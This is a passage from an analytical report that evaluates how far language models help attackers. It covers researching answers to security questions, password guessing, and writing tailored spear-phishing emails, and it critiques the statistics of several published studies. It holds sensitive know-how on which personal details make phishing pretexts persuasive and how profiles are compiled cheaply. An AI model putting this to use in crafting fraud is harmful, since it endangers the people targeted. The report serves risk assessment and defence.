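Knowing the target helps less than one might expect. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, asked people to answer the security questions of the four largest webmail providers and then had their acquaintances guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with a password guessed 17%. According to a press report quoted in *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?*, the study had 130 participants, and trusted acquaintances guessed 28%. Guessing the five most popular answers among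 other participants found 13%. That 13% was probably inflated because the participants lived close together, so personal knowledge may have helped somewhat more than the gap between 13% and 17% suggests. The participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

Attackers were also looking up answers long before language models existed. In their slides on the Google study, Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues give the example of an intruder who got into Sarah Palin's Yahoo account in 2008, when she was running for US vice president, by answering questions about her date of birth and where she had met her husband. In some cases, this research did scale. Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite a 2005 study in which birth and marriage records were enough to deduce the mother's maiden name of at least 30% of Texans. Those records come in columns, so ordinary software could process them.

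The human baseline ranges from about 1% for three blind guesses at a surname to 30% or more for a fact in a public register.

### What a model changes

A model hardly helps an attacker guess common answers, because crowdsourcing already provides a good list cheaply. The Google researchers asked 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site to answer the same questions, and for the easy questions the replies approximated the true distribution of answers.

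A model can look up answers in newsletters and forum posts that older software could not interpret. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Profiling for Pennies* that their agent built profiles from minimal personal details with over 90% factual accuracy, each in under ten minutes and for less than $3. At that price, an attacker can afford to research ordinary people as well as public figures.

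Accuracy is the share of a profile's claims that are true, and even a perfectly accurate profile may lack the fact the provider asks for. An attacker with a 90% accurate profile may therefore be able to answer fewer than 90% of security questions. If public pages reveal the birth city of 40% of people like Solheim, and the profile is right in 90% of those cases, the attacker gets the right answer for 36% of targets. Du and colleagues had AutoProfiler infer place of birth, among other attributes, so an attacker may be able to infer some of the missing answers from hints. Other answers, such as the name of a favorite teacher, may never have appeared online.

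The uplift also depends heavily on which question the service asks. For a mother's maiden name or a childhood street, a model may add little to what people-search services already sell. Those services are less likely to have the name of somebody's first dog or favorite singer, which people mention in posts. Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite a collection of about 500 user-written questions, of which 15% asked for a pet's name and 22% for a favorite of some kind. Of the 216 questions Ariel Rabkin collected from 11 financial institutions in 2008, about a third asked for a person's name and a fifth for a place. A model might therefore add more against an account whose owner wrote the question than against one whose bank chose it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

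False answers to security questions protect better against research than against guessing. If Solheim registered "pizza" as her city of birth, an attacker who correctly works out that she was born in Ålesund will fail, but a trawling attacker who has seen other people's false answers may get in. So tests that score a profile by its accuracy will overstate how many accounts an attacker could open.

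Asking a second security question is a standard way to strengthen security, but it loses much of its value against an attacker who researches the target. The success rates multiply when an attacker guesses blindly, which is why the Google figure fell to 1%, but they don't necessarily multiply when the attacker does research. If a family-history page names both Solheim's birthplace and her father, an attacker who finds the page can answer both questions, and one who doesn't may answer neither. If such a page exists for 60% of targets, the attacker gets both answers about 60% of the time, while honest users remember both 59% of the time. A reply in the discussion under Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evaluating statistical attacks on personal knowledge questions* (2010) made the same point about human attackers, that research doesn't get much harder when there are several questions.

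The other way is to refuse common answers. Bonneau, Just and Matthews calculated that if a service rejected one surname in ten, mostly the very common ones, three guesses would be about twelve times less likely to succeed. However, 94% of people who answered "Smith" would have to pick another question. The measure also does nothing to stop an attacker who has researched the victim and found the right surname.

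All of this is inferred from related evidence. There appears to be no published study measuring how well people or models answer security questions about real strangers with a language model's help.

### Passwords as a stand-in

The most closely related experiments test password guessing. In a targeted test, researchers give a model personal facts about a user, such as a name and birth date, and count how often the user's password is among the model's first guesses. The results of these tests seem to contradict each other.

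Zou, An and Wang (2025) present PassLLM in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*. The method adapts downloadable models to guess passwords with a little extra training. They tested it on 11 collections of real passwords. With personal facts and 100 guesses per person, PassLLM found the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users, depending on the data.

Those percentages measure PassLLM's ability, while uplift is how much it improves on older tools. The researchers also report that PassLLM beat the best older tool by 15% to 46%. These must be relative gains, since a tool with a 32% success rate can't lead by 46 percentage points. The older tool would then have found between 9% and 27% of the passwords, and the uplift would be roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the headline figures.

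Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave three models the profiles of 20,000 invented users and allowed ten guesses each. The best model found 1.3% of the passwords, while five conventional methods found between 17% and 31%.

This result is weak evidence of what current models can do. The three models were tiny even by the standards of the time, and the largest had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). None had special training on passwords. The passwords belonged to software-generated profiles, so the test can't show how well either approach predicts real people's habits. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its rule-based baseline, 21.9% in one place and 33.1% in another.

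Extra training probably explains much of the conflict. *PassGPT+* (2026) compared training a password guesser on leaked passwords from scratch with starting from a model that had already learned ordinary language, and the second approach did significantly better. General knowledge of language therefore helps in guessing passwords, but apparently only when the model is also trained on real ones. A small model without that training hasn't learned common patterns such as a pet's name followed by a birth year.

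The numbers from password studies probably don't carry over to security questions. Users make up their passwords, and 100 guesses are far more than most recovery pages would allow. More importantly, password studies give the model the personal facts at the start and test whether it can turn them into likely guesses. The answer to a security question is usually a personal fact itself, and the difficult part is finding it.

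### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the missing quantity directly with volunteers who agree to let strangers research them. People have already volunteered for a similar study, on password strength, at two Italian universities. Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways* describes how 100 volunteers supplied only a first name, a surname and a photo, and a tool then found their social media accounts and merged them into profiles.

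In the new experiment, each volunteer would register answers to a dozen common security questions for a dummy account. To make the answers realistic, the researchers could pay a bonus that shrinks if a stranger guesses an answer and also if the volunteer has forgotten it six months later. Real users also have to balance making an answer hard to guess against being able to remember it. Volunteers would say afterwards, in confidence, which answers were false.

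Several kinds of attacker would then try to answer the same questions, with the same number of guesses and the same time limit:

| Attacker | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of common answers | Guessability without a profile |
| An acquaintance of the volunteer | Personal knowledge |
| A stranger with a search engine and people-search services | Research without a model |
| A stranger with the same tools and a language model | Research with a model |
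| A language model working alone | Whether the attacker needs a person at all |

The uplift is the difference between the two groups of strangers. Comparing either group with the list of common answers would mix the model's contribution with the benefit of doing research at all. Adding a sixth group that uses a downloadable model would show how much of the uplift remains when a developer restricts its own product.

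Researchers should report success after three guesses and after ten, along with the time and money each attempt took. They should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

University staff have unusually detailed public pages, so the volunteers should include people who post very little, older people and people with common names. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If strangers without a model answer a given question correctly for 20% of volunteers, and strangers with a model do so for 30%, a study would need about 290 volunteers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would usually need fewer if both groups of strangers researched the same volunteers.

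The main ethical risk is that the experiment produces accurate dossiers on real people. A separate team should hold the registered answers and not tell the attackers which guesses were right. The researchers should delete the profiles after scoring, let volunteers withdraw at any time, and warn anyone whose answers were easy to find, because they may use the same answers at a bank.

### Where the questions survive

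NIST, the US standards agency, no longer accepts knowledge-based verification in its digital identity guidelines (current edition SP 800-63-4). Abnormal's *Your security questions are already on the internet* explains that this is because anyone can research the answers, so knowing them does not prove who someone is. Abnormal is a security company that sells an alternative, but the past twenty years of research support its argument. The NIST guidelines are written for US federal agencies, and private companies elsewhere can ignore them.

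Google had reached much the same view by 2015. It used security questions only as a last resort and never as sufficient proof on their own. It found reset codes safer and more reliable, and more than 80% of users who received one by text message could complete the reset. When a service combines security questions with other checks, a correct answer alone doesn't get an attacker into the account, so a model's help with answering the questions leads to fewer stolen accounts than a test would suggest.

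Companies still use security questions, mainly for account recovery and over the telephone. Abnormal notes that a site may require a hardware key at login but still accept answers to trivia questions for account recovery. Call centres and company help desks often ask callers for a date of birth, an address or a recent payment, because a caller who has lost a phone can't receive a code on it. A clerk may also accept an approximate answer that a web form would reject, so guessability is higher than the formula gives for exact matches.

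Language models may bring security questions back into use. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes that a model write new questions for each login from a file of personal information or recent account activity, then judge whether the user's reply means the same as the reference answer. Last week's activity would be much harder to research than a birthplace, provided that the activity isn't public. An attacker could still research the answers to questions based on personal information. Judging answers by meaning also lets more wrong ones through, so the proposed system asks additional questions to compensate. These work well against someone who is guessing, but much less well against someone who has already compiled the same facts.

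## What personal detail adds to a pretext

A fraudster with a correct profile of Ingrid Solheim still has to use it to write a message she will act on. To measure the writing alone, researchers have to supply the facts, so that a weak message can't be the result of poor research. They can then vary how much detail the message uses, or who writes it.

### Four levels of workplace detail

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of personal detail in emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers, from Brigham Young University, recruited 180 working adults in the US. Each participant typed in their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants saw the emails in random order, rated how convincing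 each one was from 0 to 100, and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

| Level | Facts given to the model | Average rating | Chose to open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1 plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2 plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
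| 4 | Level 3 plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Assuming a steady trend, each additional level made the emails 2.40 points more convincing (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51), or about 7 points from the bottom level to the top. This is a modest effect, given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points.

The trend was uneven. Adding job responsibilities had no effect on stated clicks, and only Level 4 differed clearly from Level 1. An attacker can often find a person's employer and job title on a staff page, but it is much harder to find out which project two colleagues are working on. The most useful details in this experiment were therefore also the ones an attacker is least likely to find.

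Extra detail also made people less likely to report the email, a step that can protect the whole company. Among participants who did not choose the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while the share who would only delete it, which protects just the recipient, rose from 14% to 20%. Counting all responses, reports fell from about 25% to 16%.

The experiment measures what more detail adds to a message that is already somewhat tailored. It does not measure uplift in the strict sense. GPT-4o wrote every email, so there is no human baseline, and even the Level 1 emails named the employer, so there is no generic email to compare with.

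### Converting the odds

Francia and colleagues also report that each level raised the odds of a stated click by 28%. This doesn't mean 28 percentage points, or even a 28% higher probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. Three steps up multiply the odds by $1.28^3 \approx 2.10$. For someone who starts with a 32% chance of choosing the link,

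$$\frac{0.32}{0.68} \times 2.10 \approx 0.99, \qquad \frac{0.99}{1 + 0.99} \approx 50\%$$

The same odds ratio gives different gains from other starting points.

| Chance at Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 32% | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 59% | 65% | 70% | 75% |

The middle row starts at the observed average but ends well above the 43% that the researchers observed at Level 4, because their statistical model estimates the change for a given person, and people differ a great deal. Suppose half the participants start at 5% and the other half at 59%, for an average of 32%. After three steps they reach 10% and 75%, which average about 43%, in line with the observed result. The average stays lower because the cautious half rises by only 5 points.

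The raw shares imply that the odds rose by about 17% per level across the whole population. An assessor estimating how many more people would click should use that figure, or the change from 31.9% to 43.0%, because applying the 28% to an average click rate overstates the effect.

### The same facts, two kinds of writer

In September 2026, two Utah news reports, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* and the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), described new research from Brigham Young University. They reported that AI-written scams fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%.

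Those figures come from an older study by an overlapping team, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). *Engineered Persuasion* can't be the source because it had no human writers. According to the Daily Herald, the work began around three years ago and involved GPT-4, cybersecurity students and recipients who ranked the messages, all of which matches the 2024 paper. Although the research was new to the press, the model it used dates from 2023.

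The older study is better designed to measure uplift in writing, because GPT-4 and 99 students worked from the same facts. The students had learned about phishing in class and had 15 minutes to write up to four text messages each. Each of 25 targets then received 12 printed messages, six by students and six by GPT-4. The targets sorted them from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would have clicked. They put 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages and 32 of the students' 150 above the mark.

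A gap of ten messages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). A study would need roughly 650 messages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 21% and 28%.

Some of the gap between the students and GPT-4 may also come from the links rather than the writing. 71% of the students wrote a placeholder instead of a link, while GPT-4 did so only once. The researchers replaced the placeholders with shortened links, and ten of the 25 targets said that such links worried them. However, the researchers had already removed the students' worst messages, which would have helped the students' results.

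KSL also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases". In the paper, 80% is the estimated probability that GPT-4 is better than the students by any margin. The same analysis gives only a 20% probability that GPT-4's odds of a click are more than 50% higher than the students'.

KSL reported that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than those from a generic organization. This figure also seems to come from the newer study. *Engineered Persuasion* reports an odds ratio of 2.29, but that compares Level 4 with Level 1 and measures the ratio of the odds, not how many times more likely a click is. The actual shares were 43.0% and 31.9%, which differ by a factor of 1.35. Even between emails that mentioned the coworker and emails from a department or organization, the shares were 47.3% and 31.0%, a factor of about 1.5.

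The 2024 study supports the conclusion that GPT-4 wrote about as well as briefly trained students who spent around four minutes on each message. It can't show how GPT-4 would compare with a professional con artist, and it is weak evidence about current models, which write far better than GPT-4 did.

### When detail backfires

Which facts a message uses may matter more than how many it uses. In the 2024 study, each message was built around one topic, so the amount of detail was roughly constant. Targets said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. The difference between topics was statistically significant, unlike the one between GPT-4 and the students.

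Personal detail can also make an email less convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, participants explained what had made their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails convincing or unconvincing. Of 329 comments about personal relevance, 109 counted against the email. Some emails got facts wrong, mentioning a task the person never did or a team that didn't exist. Others were too vague, naming an event or a purpose without the specifics a real colleague would have included.

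GPT-4o invented wrong details even though the participants themselves had supplied correct facts. Correct facts don't guarantee a correct pretext, since a story needs more material than the profile contains.

A detail is evidence about who sent the message. A recipient can weigh it by comparing how often a genuine colleague would get it right with how often a stranger would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

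$$\text{new odds that the sender is genuine} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{stranger})}$$

Suppose Solheim thinks a colleague would name the right project 99% of the time and a stranger only 20%. A correct detail then multiplies the odds that the person is a colleague by about 5, but a wrong one divides them by 80, so one mistake can more than cancel two correct details.

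Now suppose strangers can use a language model to find the right project 90% of the time. A correct detail should then multiply the odds by only 1.1, so Solheim learns almost nothing from it. If she still believes that only insiders know such things, she will trust the message far too much. A wrong detail still divides the odds by 10, so errors remain a useful warning.

The risk of error limits how much detail an attacker should use. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 raised stated clicks by 6.7 percentage points when participants supplied the coworker and the project. If an attacker's information about each is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time. Suppose a mistake in either cuts stated clicks to 20%, an invented figure. The average at Level 4 is then $0.81 \times 43.0\% + 0.19 \times 20\% = 38.6\%$, and the gain over Level 3 shrinks to 2.3 points.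 If both details were right less than about 71% of the time, adding them would reduce stated clicks below Level 3.

Some messages failed although their facts were right, because something else about them was out of place. Of 62 comments about the choice of channel, 58 were negative, typically because a real request of that kind would have come by phone or through a workplace chat. Comments about the requested action were also mostly negative, 123 out of 161. A phishing message has to ask for something, so personal detail can make the request more plausible but can't remove the part that people distrust most. (The researchers asked everyone for reasons for and against, so these counts show which features people noticed, but not how often each one ruins a message.)

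Newer models would probably fix some of these problems, such as the stock phrases and excessive flattery that participants complained about, because those are faults of writing. But however well the model writes, an attacker would still have to find out that the roofing company always confirms bank details by phone, and that may not be written down anywhere public.

### Messages built from Instagram posts

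In the studies described so far, participants supplied the facts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) instead used public posts from 200 Instagram accounts and had five models write 17,916 emails based on them. All five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, are well behind current ones.

The researchers then showed 70 people a small selection of emails. Half saw three of the generated emails, half saw three real phishing emails from an industry database, and everyone saw two harmless emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the generated emails an average suspicion score of 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

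Most of the real "spear phishing" in this comparison was generic by the study's own measure. A panel of three models classified 3,937 of an initial 6,000 emails from the database as spear phishing. When the models scored those 3,937 emails for quality, they judged only 8.6% to be personalized, compared with 75% to 92% of the generated ones. The comparison changes both the writer and the amount of tailoring, so it can't show how much each contributed to the large gap.

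Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues argue that context from social media mattered more than fluent writing, because the gaps between generated and real emails were largest for personalization and the sender's credibility. But fluency also differed a great deal. The panel judged the language natural in nearly all the generated emails but in only 51% of the real ones.

The database is also biased because it contains phishing that somebody recognized and reported. The most convincing real messages are the least likely to be in it. The researchers note that some of the real emails may be AI-assisted, which would make their comparison conservative. That is a fair point about authorship, but it doesn't mean the emails were any more personalized.

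Real samples are a reasonable baseline for testing whether a new method produces better phishing messages than the ones people commonly report. But they are a bad baseline for measuring what a model adds to a skilled attacker's work, or what personal detail adds to a model's messages. Researchers would need human-written messages based on the same Instagram posts to measure the first, and model-written messages based on no posts to measure the second.

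The result may also depend as much on the harmless emails as on the phishing. Readers in the first group gave the harmless emails a suspicion score of 3.11, so they found genuine messages more suspicious than the fakes. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old office email may well look odd out of context.

A more basic problem is that the readers were not the targets, so they could see that an email looked personal but not whether its details were true. The generated emails typically contained 17 to 50 names of people, places, organizations and the like. Only one or two of these came from the target's posts, and the models made up most of the rest. The targets might have caught some of these inventions, as participants in *Engineered Persuasion* did.

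Among the generated emails alone, without the real phishing, readers tended to find an email less suspicious if they rated it as more personalized (a rank correlation of −0.49). This agrees with the effect of depth in *Engineered Persuasion*, but the same readers gave both scores, and a reader who likes an email may rate it well on both.

In their survey of phishing text, Chen and colleagues identify a related gap. Models can make up a plausible personal context when they have no facts about the target, but it is unclear whether this works as well as real information. If it did, an attacker could skip much of the reconnaissance. The complaints about invented teams and tasks suggest that it doesn't, at least when the recipient can check the details from memory.

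### Ratings, stated intentions and clicks

Ratings and stated clicks don't always agree, even within one experiment. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's messages and the students' had nearly the same average rank, 6.41 and 6.58 out of 12, but their shares of stated clicks were 28% and 21%. In *Engineered Persuasion*, the average rating rose slightly from Level 2 to Level 3 while stated clicks stayed flat.

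The mismatch is larger in a small group of Level 4 emails. The published totals imply that 58 Level 4 emails fell outside the main group, in which a named sender mentioned the coworker. Their average rating was about 57, the same as at Level 1, but participants chose the link for only 12 of them (21%), compared with 32% at Level 1. We can't explain the difference from a group this small and uneven in its makeup, but it shows that two sets of emails can have equal average ratings and quite different shares of stated clicks.

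Stated clicks are even further from real clicks. All 180 participants knew that the emails were simulated, had just typed in the facts that the emails used, and had to read every message. Solheim might delete the same email unread, or click on it while talking to a customer. Knowing about the test could lower the stated rate, because people don't like to admit that they would fall for a scam, while having to read every message could raise it. So the 43% at Level 4 is not even a rough estimate of a real click rate.

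Comparisons of stated intentions between conditions are more reliable than the levels themselves. If the survey setting distorts every condition about equally, their ranking will usually stay the same, so stated intentions can help researchers decide which kinds of detail to test in the field. But the distortion may be unequal when the conditions differ in their errors. Someone studying an email for a survey is more likely to notice a nonexistent team than someone clearing an inbox, so a survey could exaggerate how much a wrong detail weakens a pretext.

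The size of an effect in a survey doesn't carry over to real clicks either. Stated clicks rose by a factof of 1.35 from Level 1 to Level 4, whereas *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found that tailored emails almost tripled real clicks compared with generic ones. In another field test, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) recorded clicks from 12% of a control group and 54% of people who received fully AI-automated messages. These results don't contradict the survey, because its lowest level was already tailored to the employer, but they show why nobody should multiply a real click rate by a ratio from a survey.

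Ratings by outsiders are the weakest substitute, because outsiders can judge whether a message is fluent and looks personal but not whether it fits the target. A developer who has only these ratings can claim that a model writes plausible phishing. To claim that one kind of detail persuades better than another, the developer needs ratings or stated choices from the targets themselves. A claim about how many people would click requires a field experiment.

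Even a real click is only a proxy for the disclosure or payment the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues note that few studies measure these outcomes, and that people who recognize a message as phishing may still click or pay. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that led to similar advice for companies, which was to count leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. A click rate doesn't measure what matters most to Solheim's employer, which is how often she would change the bank details and how often she would warn a colleague.

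## Field experiments from search to click

Experiments that send tailored phishing emails to real inboxes are rare because they involve deceiving people. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed their emails to outsiders partly because testing them on the Instagram users themselves would have raised serious ethical concerns.

Two research teams have run the whole sequence, from searching for a person to recording a click, and compared a model's emails with a human's. Their results conflict. Heiding and colleagues found that volunteers clicked on automated and human-written emails equally often. Czybik and colleagues found that university staff clicked on individually written human emails more than twice as often as on automated ones.

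| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers from in and around universities | 7,741 employees of a German university |
| What recipients expected | "Targeted marketing emails" | A phishing exercise in the coming weeks |
| What the search started from | Name, affiliation and field of work | Email address |
| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small downloadable models |
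| Human-written emails | One email for the whole group | 100 emails, each for one person |
| Click rate, generic | 12% | 3.7% and 4.1% |
| Click rate, human | 54% | 24.2% |
| Click rate, automated | 54% | 10.0% |

### Parity among 101 volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, more than a year before the journal version. Volunteers signed up in return for a $5 gift card or donation and stated their affiliation and field. The researchers didn't mention phishing or say they would track clicks.

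They divided the volunteers at random into four groups. A control group received an adapted piece of real spam, which advertised a research workshop. Another group received an email that the researchers had written themselves, following published advice on persuasion. For the automated emails, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the profile. The last group's emails came from the same system, but two researchers checked each one and could correct it. The published percentages imply these counts:

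| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

In the experiment, the click rate was 42 percentage points higher for the automated emails than for the spam, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 65 points.

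The evidence that the model matched human experts is much weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but with about 25 people in each group, the difference between them is uncertain by roughly 28 percentage points either way. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large difference, and a sample that small can easily miss a moderate one.

All 24 people in the "human expert" group received the same email, apart from their names. It came from a supposed researcher at a well-known university, offered a place on a cross-disciplinary project and gave a deadline. The researchers call this email "semi-personalized" and the model's emails "hyper-personalized", because the model's emails could include details about a person's own projects and collaborators. Because the study tested only one human-written email, the interval in the table understates the uncertainty about how well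 human experts in general would do.

The human experts might have gotten more clicks if they had researched each recipient, so this is a weak human baseline. But the result also casts doubt on the value of the model's research, because the emails that used it didn't get detectably more clicks than the human email, which involved no research on individuals. Most of the jump from 12% to 54% may therefore have come from finding a pretext that appeals to academics, which a person did once for the whole group. Recipients did notice the personalization, though. About 40% of those who explained their reactions to the automated emails mentioned it as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% for the human email.

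One pretext can work on a group of students and researchers because they want similar things. At a roofing company, an email that suits Ingrid Solheim would make little sense to a roofer, so researching each person might matter more there. Heiding and colleagues likewise don't expect their own email to work on larger and more varied groups.

A formatting mistake also makes the human result harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, or about 73%. The researchers compare this rate with the 54% for the whole group, but that group includes the faulty emails. Among the 13 people who received the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%. The gap between 73% and 38% could be chance (p = 0.12), or the bigger link may have been easier to notice. If the mistake did attract clicks, the proper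 human baseline is nearer 38% and the model outperformed it rather than matching it, though an estimate based on 13 people is very rough.

Human corrections made no visible difference. The two researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, usually by only one or a few words, and corrected the underlying research for 8%.

The researchers graded 88% of the profiles as accurate and containing enough information. Another 8% described the right person but had little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. However, the volunteers had already stated their affiliation and field, which the researchers say made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. An attacker who picks Solheim from her company's staff page starts with much the same information, so the 88% may be realistic for that kind of attack. It is weak evidence of how well an attacker would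 do with only a personal email address.

These click rates should not be generalized to ordinary email users. The volunteers had agreed to receive tailored emails, which probably made them more willing to click a link. Even the adapted spam had a 12% click rate, although the researchers had expected less than 5%.

Heiding and colleagues present parity as a sign of rapid progress, because models had needed human help to match experts a year earlier. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), by several of the same researchers, tested 112 people. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30–44% of recipients and human-written ones from 69–79%. Between the two studies, the click rate for model-written emails rose by 10 to 24 points, while the rate for human-written ones fell by 15 to 25. Human experts presumably didn't get worse at phishing in a year, and both the participants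 and the human-written emails had changed, so the narrowing gap is poor evidence of how much the models improved.

### A large trial and its headline

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment inside TU Braunschweig's regular security training. Their system started from each employee's email address and found public data for 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Small language models then extracted facts from up to five web pages per person, combined them into a profile, and wrote an email from one of several invented senders. Most of the emails were conference invitations, requests to collaborate or administrative notices.

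The other 3,731 employees had no public data, so they could receive only generic emails. A person wrote one generic email, which imitated a password reset, and GPT-4o wrote the other, which invited staff to take a survey about internal communication. For a human baseline, a senior researcher with phishing experience wrote individual emails to 100 randomly chosen people, using the same web pages as the models and spending seven minutes on each email.

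| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by a human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Personalized by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The published click rate of 10.0% for the models' personalized emails is a share of emails sent, while the other three published rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the models' rate is 10.4%, so the published figure slightly understates their success.

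A bigger problem is that the headline result compares largely different groups of staff. Czybik and colleagues report that personalization raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. They compared all personalized emails, including the 99 written by a human, with all generic ones. But 85% of the delivered generic emails went to staff without public data, who received no personalized emails. These people may differ in many ways from colleagues with a page on the university's website. For example, some may rarely read their work email.

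The researchers anticipated this problem, so they set aside 600 people who did have public data and sent them generic emails, half written by the human and half by the model. This group allows a much fairer comparison. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails, with staff grouped by the length of the profile the models wrote.

| Staff | Personalized by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a human |
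|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| All with public data | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| No public data | none sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

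Among people with public data, the personalized emails got 1.5 times as many clicks as the model's generic email. The 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 2.4, so the data only just allow for no advantage at all. Against the human's generic email, the factor is 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5). Pooling the two generic emails gives 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5). Personalization probably did help, then, but by clearly less than the headline suggests. (The paper prints 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic emails in the fourth row, because it divides by emails sent there. With that denominator throughout, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.7.)

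The survey invitation is probably the better of the two baselines, because the password reset closely resembled emails from the university's earlier training, so staff had practice spotting it. Those earlier campaigns, in 2024, got clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff. A click rate of 10.4% would be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

Even within one group of staff, the emails differed in more than personalization. A conference invitation and a survey invitation give people different reasons to click, and GPT-4o, which wrote the survey invitation, was a stronger model than those that wrote the personalized emails. An experiment could isolate the effect of personal detail by sending everyone a conference invitation and varying only whether it mentions the recipient's work.

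The benefit to an attacker who writes to a whole organization is smaller still, because about half the staff had no public data to use. If 1,000 people in a similar workforce all received the survey invitation, about 51 would click. If those with public data received personalized emails instead, about 69 of the 1,000 would click, an increase of roughly a third.

Several of the researchers work at BIFOLD, whose press release, *AI Goes Phishing*, gives inconsistent figures. Its subtitle describes AI-generated phishing as three times as effective as generic phishing, but its text gives a factor of 2.4. Dividing 10.0% by 4.1% gives 2.4, but in the paper, 2.4 is the factor by which the human's personalized emails outperformed the models'. A multiple quoted from this study is clear only if it comes with the two emails being compared and the group of people it is based on.

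### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

In this experiment, people with long profiles clicked on personalized emails half as often as people with shorter profiles, and barely more often than on generic ones. That difference between long and shorter profiles is far too large to be chance, although more public data might be expected to make an attack more persuasive.

Czybik and colleagues blame the way the models used the data. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more, reused fewer details and drifted away from the person's main subjects. But the measured differences in the emails are small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. In 70% of the emails based on long profiles, the most frequent words barely overlapped with those in the profile, compared with 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones. Such small differences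 seem unlikely to have halved the click rate.

The long profiles may have been worse to begin with. They resembled the source text much less than the short ones did, possibly because the models summarized more or made more things up. The researchers noticed that some profiles combined details about people with similar names. Francia and colleagues found that incorrect details raise suspicion, and a longer profile gives a model more chances to include one.

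Another possibility is that the two groups differed. People with long profiles are probably more often professors, who get many unwanted conference invitations and may delete them by habit. The group with long profiles doesn't seem to have been more careful in general, because it clicked on 5.5% of generic emails, the same rate as the group with short profiles, though each figure is based on only ten clicks.

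The emails written by the human could help separate these explanations. If recipients with long profiles also ignored those emails, the cause would be the recipients rather than the models. The published results don't divide the human's 99 emails by profile length, and there may be too few to tell.

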